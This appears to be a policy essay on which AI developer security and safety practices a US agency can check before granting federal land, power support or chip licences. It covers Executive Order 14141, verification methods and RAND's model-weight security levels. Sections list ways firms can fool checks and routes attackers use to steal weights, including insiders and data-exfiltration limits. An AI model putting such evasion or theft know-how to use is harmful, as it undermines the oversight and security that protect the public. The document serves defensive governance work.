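# Which safety and security practices a government can check before giving AI developers land, power or chip licences

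## Public land, power and chip licences, and what has been asked in return

Companies that build the most capable AI systems depend partly on governments for land, power and chips. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, in a data centre that may draw as much electricity as a city. In the United States, federal agencies own land where such data centres can be built, can help finance the power plants that supply them, and decide which advanced chips may leave the country. An agency can attach conditions when it grants any of these. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to ask for security measures and model testing from companies that build on federal land. President Trump revoked the order six months later, and what agencies should ask for has been unsettled since. The answer depends largely on what can be checked, because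 a promise in a lease does little unless someone can find out whether the company keeps it.

Federal land, publicly supported power or finance, and chip export licences are public inputs to AI development: things a developer needs and a government grants. A condition is a duty that the recipient accepts in exchange, either before the grant or for as long as it lasts. The recipients that matter most are frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their most valuable asset is their model weights, the numbers that training adjusts until a model performs well. The weights are stored as computer files, which are easy to carry off, and whoever copies them can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use.

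### Leases, loans and licences

Agencies usually provide public land through a lease. The military departments lease parts of their bases under 10 U.S.C. 2667, which *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (National Law Review, 2026) explains. By default, such a lease runs for at most five years and the department can revoke it at will. The department's secretary may grant a longer term, or give up the right to revoke, after finding that this promotes the national defence or serves the public interest. The department must hold a competition unless a public-interest finding excuses it. The base need not buy anything from its tenant. The Energy and Interior Departments have their own statutes, and Interior can also grant a right of way for power facilities on public land. The projects can be very large, such as the data centre campus planned for the Energy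 Department's former enrichment site at Paducah (Tamborrino, *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, 2026).

Government help with power and construction is mostly financial. An agency can make a loan, guarantee another lender's loan, give a grant, or sign an offtake agreement, which is a contract to buy a plant's output in advance so that the builder can borrow against the expected income. An official has to sign each of these and can refuse until the company agrees to terms. But companies normally claim tax incentives by meeting the requirements in the tax law, so Congress would usually have to add any conditions to the law.

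Chip exports need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The applicant is normally the company shipping the chips, and it may have no part in training models.

How much an agency can ask for depends on how badly the company wants what it offers, and developers have not always been strongly drawn to federal land. When the Army, the Air Force and other agencies offered sites in 2025, the results were mixed. According to the National Law Review, developers appeared wary of federal leasing restrictions, environmental review and base security when they could find comparable private land. *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands*, from the research institute RAND, examined 12 sites of the Defense Department (now styled the Department of War) and 17 of the Energy Department. Nearly all lacked the generating capacity for a one-gigawatt data centre, and at that scale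 the energy equipment costs about as much as building the data centre. An agency can therefore ask for less in return for a site without power. Agencies' bargaining position may be improving, since local opposition to data centres has grown and a military base can offer some protection from local land-use rules.

### Conditions before and after the signature

An agency can ask for the same practice at different stages of a grant, and what it has to check depends on the stage. The Army's current leasing programme, for example, moves from a solicitation to selection, then to a binding term sheet and finally to a lease, according to *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (law firm Holland & Knight, 2026).

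Officials weigh conditions for selection when they compare bidders. The evidence is a proposal, so they judge intentions and track record. A bidder with a thin security plan can still win if its financing is better, and after selection the plan is binding only if the agency copies it into the contract.

A condition before signing has to be met only when the agreement is signed. The Army, for example, requires a completed environmental review before it signs a lease. The agency needs the evidence only once, and it needs no power to punish because it can decline to sign. But a company can meet the condition and let the practice lapse afterwards.

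A duty that runs with the grant, lasting as long as the lease, loan or licence, suits practices such as guarding model weights, which are worth little if they stop. It also demands the most from the agency, which must check compliance at intervals and have a way to respond to a breach. On a military base, the obvious sanction is to revoke the lease at will, but a secretary may waive that right, and a developer about to spend billions on a building has every reason to ask for the waiver. Enforcement is harder still with chips, because once they have shipped, the licensing office can refuse the next licence but cannot easily recover them.

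For example, to check how a developer protects model weights, an agency could ask bidders to describe their protections, ask the winner for an independent assessor's report before signing, or send an inspector every year of a 25-year lease. Each option costs more than the one before and provides better evidence.

### Executive Order 14141

Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), is the fullest American attempt to attach such conditions to public land, power or chip licences. Biden signed it on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. Under the order, the Secretaries of Defense and Energy were each to identify, if possible, at least three sites on their departments' land for a "frontier AI data center", open a competition for leases by 31 March 2025 and announce winners by 30 June. The data centers were meant to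 be running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

The definition of a frontier AI data centre covered any AI data centre that could be used, within a reasonable time, to develop a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art in performance or in the computing resources used to develop it. It set no numerical threshold that could become outdated, but someone would have had to judge what the state of the art was for each site.

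Seven clauses of section 4 relate to security or safety. The last column of the table is an assessment of whether an inspector could have checked compliance in January 2025 from the wording alone.

| Clause | What it called for | When it applied | Checkable as written? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(e) | A plan of laboratory-security measures, including access rules for people and materials | Bidding | Yes, that a plan existed; the clause set no minimum standard |
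| 4(g)(iv) | Safety and security measures proposed for the site, and the ability to carry them out | Selection | Only by judgement; there was no scoring rule |
| 4(h)(iv) | Adherence to cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards, with model weights in scope | Life of the lease | No; the government had still to name the standards |
| 4(h)(v) | A signed memorandum on research and evaluation of AI models | Around signing | Yes for the signature; no for the testing |
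| 4(h)(vi) | Reports on investors, and limits on those the Secretaries deem a security risk | Life of the lease | Largely, from financial records, once the Secretaries had named names |
| 4(h)(vii) | Recurring assessments, with the government, of what the models mean for national security | Life of the lease | In part; the clause fixed no interval or method |
| 4(i) | Heightened safeguards for computing hardware, including high-impact federal cloud standards | Life of the lease, by regulation | In part; the cloud standards existed, the regulation did not |

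Clause 4(h)(iv) was the most ambitious of these. It reached facilities, equipment, data and other property, "including AI model weights", that anyone developed, acquired, modified, used or stored at the site or in the course of work there. On a literal reading, weights that a company trained at the site would have stayed under the duty after the company moved them somewhere else, and so would weights trained elsewhere and merely stored at the site. But the duty was to follow standards that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, had yet to pick out. NIST was to start from standards already available, and general ones for computer security did exist. For frontier training in particular, the order left the AI Safety Institute, a small testing body inside NIST, to write security guidelines as part of the "ongoing improvement" of the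 scheme, with no deadline. (The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.)

The timetable made this worse. Solicitations were to close within 30 days of issue, so if agencies kept to schedule, bidders would have submitted their security plans by the end of April. The lease frameworks that would contain the standards were not due until 30 June. Unless NIST moved faster than required, bidders would have described their protections without knowing the level they had to reach, and officials would have ranked those descriptions against each other.

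Compliance with clause 4(h)(v), by contrast, is easy to check, because anyone can confirm that a company has signed a memorandum with the Commerce Department. The memorandum was meant to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models at the site, in order to assess national-security and other significant risks. But the clause did not specify how many models the institute would test, whether it would see them before release, how much access it would have, or what would follow from a bad result. A company could have signed, cooperated slowly, and remained in compliance. A demanding institute might have negotiated stricter terms in the memorandum, but the order set no minimum for it to insist on.

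Clause 4(i) based its security requirements for computing hardware on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), the government's scheme for vetting the cloud services its agencies use. FedRAMP's high-impact level is meant for systems whose compromise could do severe or catastrophic harm, and it has written controls that independent assessors test. The Defense Department had a year to issue regulations, backed by penalties, that required conformity with "appropriate" standards from that level, and it had to review the regulations at least annually. The Energy Department was to impose substantively the same rules on its own sites as far as the law allowed. Of all the security terms, this one came closest to something an inspector could use. However, FedRAMP was developed for cloud services sold to government rather than private training clusters, and someone still had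 to decide which of its standards were appropriate.

The order also appears to contain a drafting error. Clause 4(i) builds on requirements established under 4(g)(iv), but 4(g)(iv) is a selection criterion, and the security standards are in 4(h)(iv). Two other cross-references also cite 4(g) instead of 4(h). One cites 4(g)(ii) for the clean-power rules, which are in 4(h)(ii), and the other places the leasing contracts under 4(g). Somebody probably added a subsection late and missed a few references. A tenant's lawyer might still have used the error to challenge the security requirements.

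The discretion the order gave the Secretaries was a bigger problem than its drafting. The solicitation rules, selection criteria and lease terms applied only so far as the Secretaries judged them to serve national defence, national security or the public interest. Safety and security was one of sixteen selection criteria, alongside financing, labour standards, water use and experience with permits, and it had no set weighting. A Secretary who thought the term on securing model weights would scare off good bidders could have dropped it without breaking the order. The owner and operator could also be different companies, so the company that signed a lease might have had no model of its own to protect or submit for testing.

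None of the ten lease terms required a published safety policy, a report when a model or its safeguards failed, or an outside audit. The order mainly addressed the risk of theft from frontier developers, and only 4(h)(v) and 4(h)(vii) addressed the risk that what they build might itself be dangerous.

### Revocation and what followed

The day after Biden signed Executive Order 14141, the law firm Gibson Dunn suggested in *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025) that the outgoing and incoming administrations might agree on the effort. This was partly right, as Trump kept the offer of land but revoked Biden's order when he signed Executive Order 14318 on 23 July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The Defense Department's hardware regulations were not due for almost another six months.

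Order 14318 offers more than its predecessor and requires less in return. The Commerce Department is to launch financial support that could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements. Agencies are to speed up environmental review and permits. The Interior and Energy Departments are to authorise the use of suitable sites, and the Defense Department is to lease land on its bases through competition when its Secretary finds this necessary or desirable.

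A project qualifies for this help in any of four ways: its lead sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital, it adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load, it protects national security, or one of four Secretaries designates it. The first two tests are easy to check, and both concern size. Since the order defines a data centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work, every such project appears to qualify under the megawatt test. Makers of the necessary parts, from gas turbines to semiconductors, can qualify too.

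No condition on a developer's safety or security practices remains in the order, which has only general wording on security. It directs agencies to identify existing financial support "consistent with the protection of national security", and it makes leases on bases subject to "security and force protection considerations", a phrase about the safety of the base and its personnel.

Trump's order removed the instruction to impose conditions, but agencies can still impose them. Section 10 preserves whatever authority the law gives each agency, and the leasing statutes still let an agency negotiate terms when it leases out land. The Army set such terms in its request for proposals of 19 November 2026, which covers nine bases, limits bidders to majority-American companies and includes cybersecurity and supply-chain requirements. RAND has recommended that the government write formal guidelines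 for data-centre partnerships that cover security responsibilities, among other subjects.

Section 5 of Order 14318 presumes that an agency lacks substantial control over a project when federal money covers less than half of its cost, which spares a loan to that project an environmental review. Detailed model security duties in the loan might weaken that presumption, and a borrower in a hurry would point this out. The risk may have shrunk since. Earthjustice, an environmental group quoted in TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026), complained that the permitting bill then before Congress would exempt loans and loan guarantees from such review.

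Washington's recent steps on AI safety have been voluntary. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, and on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The signatories promised internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The government appoints no auditor and prescribes no testing method, as Business Standard noted in *US AI accord*. Falling short of the Accord does not by itself give an agency grounds to end a company's lease or call in its loan. The interagency "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced on 4 October is to report on the risks and opportunities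 of AI within 120 days.

Congress did attach a financial condition to new data centres at the end of 2026. The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, and Trump signed it on 3 December. Federal regulators will require new data centres to have plans to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or to build their own supply (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). In the Senate's version, the rule applied above 20 megawatts, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the interstate grid, was to set the protections. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a sponsor of the bill, estimated that data centres would contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, some $35 billion more than under existing policy (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means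 for data centers*). Heinrich's fact sheet on the bill also listed a requirement for utilities to report separately the electricity they sell to data centres. A regulator can use that figure to compare what a data centre uses with what it pays, without relying on the operator for either number.

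## How an agency checks a claim, and what makes a practice checkable

An official sent to enforce Biden's lease term on model weights would have had no standard to apply and no agreed way to look for a breach. Regulators in other industries have worked on this problem for decades. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how American regimes get private firms to adopt security measures and draws lessons for AI developers.

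The RAND team counts seven regimes but lists eight cases. Three protect sites and networks whose failure could harm the public: high-risk chemical facilities, nuclear reactors and the electricity grid. Three cover companies that handle government information: classified files, sensitive defence data or federal agencies' cloud data. The other two cover health records and payment cards. The researchers compared who runs each regime, what it requires and how it secures compliance. They also reviewed the literature and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025. Few of them worked at AI companies at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

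Mitch and colleagues found four elements in every regime: a lead body with enough authority, staff and expertise; written security requirements; a way to verify compliance; and a way to enforce it. Where one element was weak, firms complied less and left more gaps. But the team had little public data on how secure the firms were, so it could not say which regime works best. The study is therefore better evidence of how checks fail than of how much a sound check improves security.

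### Six ways to check

The table lists the main ways to check a claim, from weakest to strongest.

| Way of checking | What the agency receives | Skill it needs | How a firm can fool it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attestation | A signed statement that the firm meets the requirement | Legal drafting | Sign without looking, or read the requirement loosely |
| Documents | Plans, policies, logs and other records | Enough security knowledge to spot what is missing | Write a good plan and ignore it |
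| Certificate from an accredited body | An outside assessor's finding against a standard | Knowledge of what the standard covers and who vouches for the assessor | Put only the tidiest part of the business forward, or pick a lenient assessor |
| Inspection | Its own staff's observations and interviews | Engineers who can read system settings and, for AI, code | Prepare for an announced visit and steer the inspectors |
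| Testing | The result of a mock attack or a model evaluation | Specialist attackers or evaluators, who are scarce | Strengthen only the system under test, or submit a different model |
| Continuous monitoring | A stream of data, such as scan results or access logs | Staff and software to read the stream | Keep some systems out of the sensors' reach, or alter the data |

The ranking is rough. A surprise inspection by good engineers can be worth more than a data feed that the firm controls.

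Attestation takes little work to collect, so agencies with thousands of firms to oversee tend to start with it, but its record is poor. In the early years of HIPAA, the law that protects health records, the Department of Health and Human Services relied mainly on firms' assessments of themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread non-compliance, including many organisations without basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample and found contractors that lacked multifactor authentication and protected sensitive information poorly. The department now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment. Some of these failures probably came from confusion, since small health providers told government auditors that they lacked the expertise to assess their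 own risks. A frontier developer would have more trouble claiming this. A developer's signed statement still has some value, because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency can be a crime.

Documents are more useful when they come from a firm's ordinary work. A consultant can write a security plan in a week, but a year's log of who opened the weight files is harder to invent, especially if it has to match door records and staff lists. The agency also needs people who can judge what they read. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), a study of food, chemical and pollution rules, cites a congressional audit of meat inspection. The Agriculture Department had inspectors in every plant, but they typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plants' plans for controlling contamination.

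A certificate lets the agency rely on an outside assessor's expertise, but its reliability depends on the assessor's tools. Researchers who tested the scanners used to certify firms under the payment card standard found that some missed known weaknesses, so firms with serious security holes obtained certificates. A certificate can also leave out the systems the agency needs to check. Federal agencies can use several frontier models through government-approved cloud services, but Mitch and colleagues point out that this does not oblige the developers to apply the full set of controls to the internal systems on which they build the models.

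Inspection depends on having enough staff. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, and at one point the department had 60 investigators, each responsible for at least 16,000 of them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an agency could get to know each one well. But inspectors can miss what they are not equipped to detect. American meat inspectors long relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which is a poor way to find bacteria. An inspector who tours a data centre can check locks and badges without learning whether the model inside is dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses how to verify that a developer keeps to its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Most of the technical tools are immature, so a government that needed to verify this soon would probably have to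 let inspectors read the developer's code.

An agency can get its own results through testing, which could mean a mock attack by government specialists to check security, or an evaluation of what a model can do. A clean result shows only that these testers found nothing in the time they had, and the model tested may differ from the one the developer releases. *Attestable Audits* (2025) offers a partial remedy. The developer loads the model weights, test code and test data into a sealed area of a processor, which runs the test and issues a cryptographic proof tying the result to fingerprints of those exact files. The agency never has to see the weights. The proof can't show that the test was a good one, and the agency still has to confirm that the developer is running the same weights elsewhere.

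Continuous monitoring is most useful for deciding where to inspect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects performance indicators and event reports from reactor operators, then sends inspectors to sites with recurring or serious problems. Payment card and federal cloud assessors use automated scans for a similar purpose. These scans look for known weaknesses, but the most capable attackers may use unknown ones. Employees can report some of what monitoring misses, and the strictest of the RAND team's model regimes for AI protects staff who report violations.

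### What a pass is worth

When an agency passes an applicant, the chance that the applicant really complies depends on what share of applicants comply and how often the check passes those that don't.

Suppose 100 firms apply and 60 comply. The check passes 95% of the compliers, which is 57 firms, and 40% of the rest, which is 16. Of the 73 firms that pass, 57 comply, or 78%. A stricter check passes the same 57 compliers but only 10% of the rest, which is 4 firms. Of the 61 firms that pass this check, 57 comply, or 93%.

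Reducing the number of compliant firms that wrongly fail would have helped much less. If the first check had passed every compliant firm, the share would have risen only from 78% to 79%. An agency with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on catching firms that don't comply, though wrongly failing a compliant applicant also does harm.

Two weak checks can also be as informative as one stronger check. If each passes 95% of the firms that comply and 40% of those that don't, and their errors are independent, about 89% of the firms that pass both will comply. If both assessors read the same security plan, their errors are not independent, and most of the benefit disappears.

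The results also depend on how many firms comply to begin with. If only 30 of the 100 firms comply, about half of those that pass the lenient check are compliant, compared with 80% of those that pass the strict one. With only four or five frontier developers in the market, these percentages are better understood as how confident an agency should be that an applicant that passes complies.

### Rules on means, results and management

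The wording of a rule also affects how easily an agency can check a practice. A rule on means requires specific measures, such as encrypting the weights and having two people approve every copy. A rule on results requires an outcome, such as keeping the weights out of unauthorised hands, and lets the firm choose the method. A rule on management requires the firm to study its own risks, write a plan and follow it.

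The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) also distinguishes rules aimed at one contributor to a risk from rules aimed at the whole problem. American pipeline regulation combines several kinds of rule. Operators must protect steel pipe from corrosion with a low-voltage current, because engineers understand corrosion and the remedy works almost everywhere. The regulator sets a formula for the maximum safe pressure but lets designers choose the steel and wall thickness. The risk of damage from digging varies by location, so each operator must write its own prevention programme and take part in a call-before-you-dig service. A general duty to avoid accidents is broader still, and an inspector can do little to enforce it until an accident happens.

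Coglianese and Lazer set out when each kind of rule is likely to work. If the government can measure results cheaply, it can regulate results. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, it can specify the means they must use. The case for management rules is strongest when results are hard to measure and firms differ or change quickly. Coglianese and the computer scientist Crum later applied this reasoning to AI. Their paper, *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), argues that fixed rules and uniform tests suit AI badly because its uses are so varied and its models change so fast.

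That argument is about AI as a whole, from cancer screening to film recommendations. The few companies that train frontier models are much more alike, which weakens the case against rules on means. Protecting a model's weights, which are a large computer file, is also a more familiar problem than predicting what a new model can do. An agency could reasonably prescribe means for protecting weights and rely on management rules for dangerous capabilities, where nobody yet knows the right method.

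Security rules that require a result are hard to check. RAND's example of such a rule for AI is to prevent sophisticated state attackers from gaining access to model weights. An agency can't confirm that a developer has succeeded, because a skilled attacker can steal the weights without leaving a trace. Regulators who can't check results tend to review plans instead. The federal chemical security programme had 18 performance standards, but each facility met them by writing a security plan for officials to review, which is much closer to a management rule. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) warns that people sometimes mislabel management rules as performance-based, which suggests that somebody has measured the result. The chemical programme lost its legal authority in 2023, so its standards are no longer enforceable.

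The evidence on management rules is mixed. Massachusetts requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but it doesn't require them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This figure is self-reported, and the law encouraged projects that would save firms money. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies deserve more attention but are unlikely to be reliable enough for environmental policy to depend on them.

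Forcing firms to follow their plans can also discourage them from studying their own operations. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a study has a 10% chance of revealing a way for a firm to save $1 million, so the firm will do the study if it costs less than $100,000. If the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a measure that helps only the public, and the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million on that measure, the study's expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm prefers not to do it. A developer bound to act on its own risk assessments has the same reason not to look hard for risks. The agency therefore has to see the assessment itself and have staff who can tell whether the developer looked hard enough.

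### Five tests for a candidate practice

A practice is usable as a condition if it passes five tests.

1. It leaves evidence. If two people must approve every copy of the weights, each copy produces a log entry. A duty to take security seriously gives an inspector nothing to ask for.
2. The evidence is hard to fake. Faking it should cost the firm more than doing the work. Records held by outsiders, such as an equipment supplier's invoices or a utility's meter readings, help because the firm would need an accomplice to change them.
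3. The evidence belongs to the firm being judged. A data centre owner's security certificate says little about a tenant that controls its own software and staff, and an evaluation of one company's model is no evidence about another's.
4. The agency can recheck it after models change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends giving each audit finding a validity period and revisiting it when a change to the system undermines its assumptions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades arrangements for overseeing AI, likewise counts periodic reassessment separately from assessment before use. A 25-year lease would outlast many generations of models.
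5. It bears on the risk. Offshore oil regulators can count workplace injuries, but, as the National Academies point out, reducing them may do little to prevent the explosions and fires that destroy a platform.

The first two tests often conflict with the last. The testing memorandum in Biden's order, for example, would have left clear evidence but shown little about whether a model was safe. A developer's judgement that its model could not help someone build a weapon is directly relevant to the risk, but an outsider may struggle to confirm it. When no single practice passes all five tests, an agency may have to pair a practice that is easy to check with one that matters more.

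### When a threat gives a firm a reason to comply

A good check changes little if nothing happens to a firm that fails it. Coglianese and Lazer make the expected penalty the central condition for management rules to work, and that penalty depends on the chance of detection and on the consequences. Splitting the consequences into the chance that the agency acts and the damage if it does gives a simple rule for a firm that cares only about money. It complies only if

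detection probability × enforcement probability × loss > cost of complying.

The cost of a practice here means its net extra cost, after subtracting what the firm gains from it. Developers already have commercial reasons to protect their model weights, so they may need little pressure to adopt basic security but much more to defend against a hostile state.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that compliance costs a developer an extra $40 million and that losing its lease would cost it $500 million. The agency has a 50% chance of detecting a breach and, if it does, a 20% chance of ending the lease. The expected loss from a breach is 0.5 × 0.2 × $500 million, or $50 million, so the developer complies. If officials become reluctant to end the lease and the 20% chance falls to 2%, the expected loss is $5 million and the developer saves money by ignoring the rule. If that chance falls to zero,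 the expected loss is zero, however often the agency inspects and however large the penalty.

Raising the penalty can weaken deterrence by making officials less willing to enforce it. If losing the lease would cost a developer $1 billion, officials may be more reluctant to end it, because that would also leave a power plant without a customer and put local jobs at risk. If the agency detects half of violations and ends the lease in 5% of those cases, the expected loss is only $25 million. A $100 million charge that the agency collects in 90% of detected cases gives an expected loss of $45 million, which is enough to deter a violation.

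The American electricity industry's reliability standards were voluntary for years, and without a credible penalty, some companies didn't fully follow them. The industry's standards body asked for legal powers, and in 2005 Congress provided for mandatory standards and penalties. Regulators elsewhere rarely use their harshest powers, according to Mitch and colleagues, and usually begin by giving the firm a deadline to fix the problem. This can work as long as the firm expects harsher action if it misses the deadline. The RAND team's illustrative regime for AI developers allows 30 days to fix a critical security failure, then imposes fines and can suspend a developer's operations.

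An agency's threat to refuse public land is believable before signing, but a developer with a good private site would lose little if refused. Once the developer has built its data centre on the public land, eviction would cost it a great deal, but the agency is much less likely to carry it out.

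## Security levels for model weights

An agency that wants to prescribe how a developer protects its weights can start from the security benchmarks in RAND's 2024 report. *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 people, including government security staff, insider-threat specialists and employees of frontier developers. It catalogues 38 ways to steal weights, sorts attackers into five classes and sets out five levels of security, SL1 to SL5, one for each class. Each level has a benchmark, a list of measures that the researchers thought a system at that level would need at a minimum.

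RAND defines each security level by the attacker that a system can hold off, which an inspector can't see. The benchmark for each level lists measures an inspector can check, such as guards, logs and encryption, but a company can have all of them and still lose its weights to an attacker that the level is meant to stop. A lease that treated a level and its benchmark as the same thing would therefore be hard to enforce.

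### Attackers and their routes

The 38 routes include familiar kinds of hacking, such as exploiting outdated software, guessing passwords, or finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. Some routes are specific to AI, such as querying a model enough times to train an imitation on its answers. Attackers can also bribe an employee, get a spy hired, or break in with guns. RAND kept a route on the list if its researchers found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for cases that had never become public.

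RAND defines five classes of attacker operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind an operation. One state can therefore run OC4 operations routinely and save OC5 operations for a few targets.

| Level | Attackers that the system should withstand | Examples of what the benchmark adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, limited permissions, a log of who opened the weights |
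| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, an outside penetration test |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Restricted ways of using the weights, staff screening, testing by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | OC4: the standard operations of leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Physically separate storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
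| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, or sealed hardware that cannot release the weights |

Each benchmark also includes everything in the levels below it. Under the definitions, a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers or most of them, but for SL5 this claim need only be plausible.

To decide which measures belong at which level, the researchers asked experts to score each attack route from 1 to 5. The score measured how likely a single operation by a given class of attacker was to succeed with that route against an average technology company with basic security. A defence against a route enters the benchmark at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for it. Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a developer needs to defend against them to reach SL4 but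 not SL3.

The scores are rough. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and RAND settled on what it calls a "center of mass" of their opinions. The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states, whose best operations rarely become public.

### From SL3 to SL5

SL2 amounts to good industry practice applied without gaps. It does not cover the threat from employees who turn against the company, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks remaining at that level. SL3 does, which changes how researchers work. Even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. They use the model through software that the security team has vetted, through a server that limits how much data comes out, or on an isolated network in a room where nobody may carry storage devices. RAND suggests limits of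 100 people for access through the server, 50 for access in the isolated room and 20 for permission to copy the weights. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals break these rules because they give the user full access to the weights.

At SL4, the developer can no longer rely on software or general-purpose machines at the critical points. It keeps the weights in a physically separate set-up, which may be one machine or a whole data centre, and uses specialised hardware for every connection to the outside. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't offer this.

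RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. One of RAND's two options for storing the weights is a sealed module that runs the model but can't output the weights. RAND knew of no existing example.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example of a limit on outgoing data | Under 1% of the weights' size a year, on one type of access | 5% of the weights' size a year, on all connections | 50 gigabytes a month out of the isolated network |
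| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Security team | 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is more | About 100 or more | No new figure |
| Existing government rules it draws on | Those for contractors holding sensitive information | Those for high-impact federal cloud services | Those for top secret intelligence |

The numbers in the limits on outgoing data still need work, although these limits look like the easiest part to write into a contract. For a model whose weights fill one terabyte, a size some frontier models had already reached in 2024, a limit of 1% a year would let out 10 gigabytes. As part of the same SL3 measure, RAND also suggests that each approved researcher might get a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. Those accounts could remove 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the model. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights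 is at most a tenth of their full size, because a thief can compress them and part of a model may be enough. On that assumption, an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take the useful part in two months.

The SL4 limit, by contrast, is strict enough to restrict legitimate use. For the same model, 5% a year is 50 gigabytes, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. That is roughly 400 tokens a second (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), enough for only a handful of people to use the model at once. A developer could spread its service over many small set-ups, each with its own limit, but every set-up would hold a copy of the weights. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free, and others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

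### Why a full checklist can miss the level

Regulators would call a security level a rule on results and its benchmark a set of rules on means. RAND doesn't claim that meeting a benchmark guarantees the result, and describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

A company can tick every item and still fall short because someone sets up a server wrongly or a researcher leaves an extra copy of the weights on an unmonitored machine. RAND stresses that heavy spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, since an attacker needs only one way in. The list may also be incomplete, because RAND assumes that states have attack methods unknown to security experts.

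The list also becomes outdated, because RAND's scores estimate what attackers could do in 2024 and AI has since made attackers stronger. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model was the first to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The Forum is an industry body for frontier developers, which have no obvious interest in exaggerating the danger their products pose to their own security. A criminal group with such a model may manage attacks that needed a state's resources two years ago. SL3 is defined by the type of attacker it must withstand, so its definition would stay the same, but the 2024 measures might no longer be enough to meet it.

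The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether the upper benchmarks would provide the intended security. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and differed over SL3 only on details.

A developer may also stop the attackers a security level covers with measures other than those RAND lists, and a lease that required RAND's exact list would make it spend money on duplicates. An agency could make the SL3 measures the default and let the developer substitute an equivalent if an independent assessor agrees in writing. The agency would still need some direct evidence that the whole system works.

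### Who can check which measures

A landlord with staff on the site can check much of the physical protection. At SL3, every path from a public area to the machines must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards sweep the premises often for intruders, for example hourly, and search periodically for planted devices. At SL4, nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the machines that hold the weights, and those machines can't share a room with untrusted equipment. An inspector can confirm most of this by walking round. An inspector with some technical training can also trace every cable that leaves the room and read its rated speed, which gives an upper bound on how fast data could leave.

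On a military base, the base's own guards keep the gate records, so a tenant would need their help to falsify them. But a developer might train a model on the base and then send copies to commercial data centres in several states, and even a perfect inspection of the base would reveal nothing about those copies.

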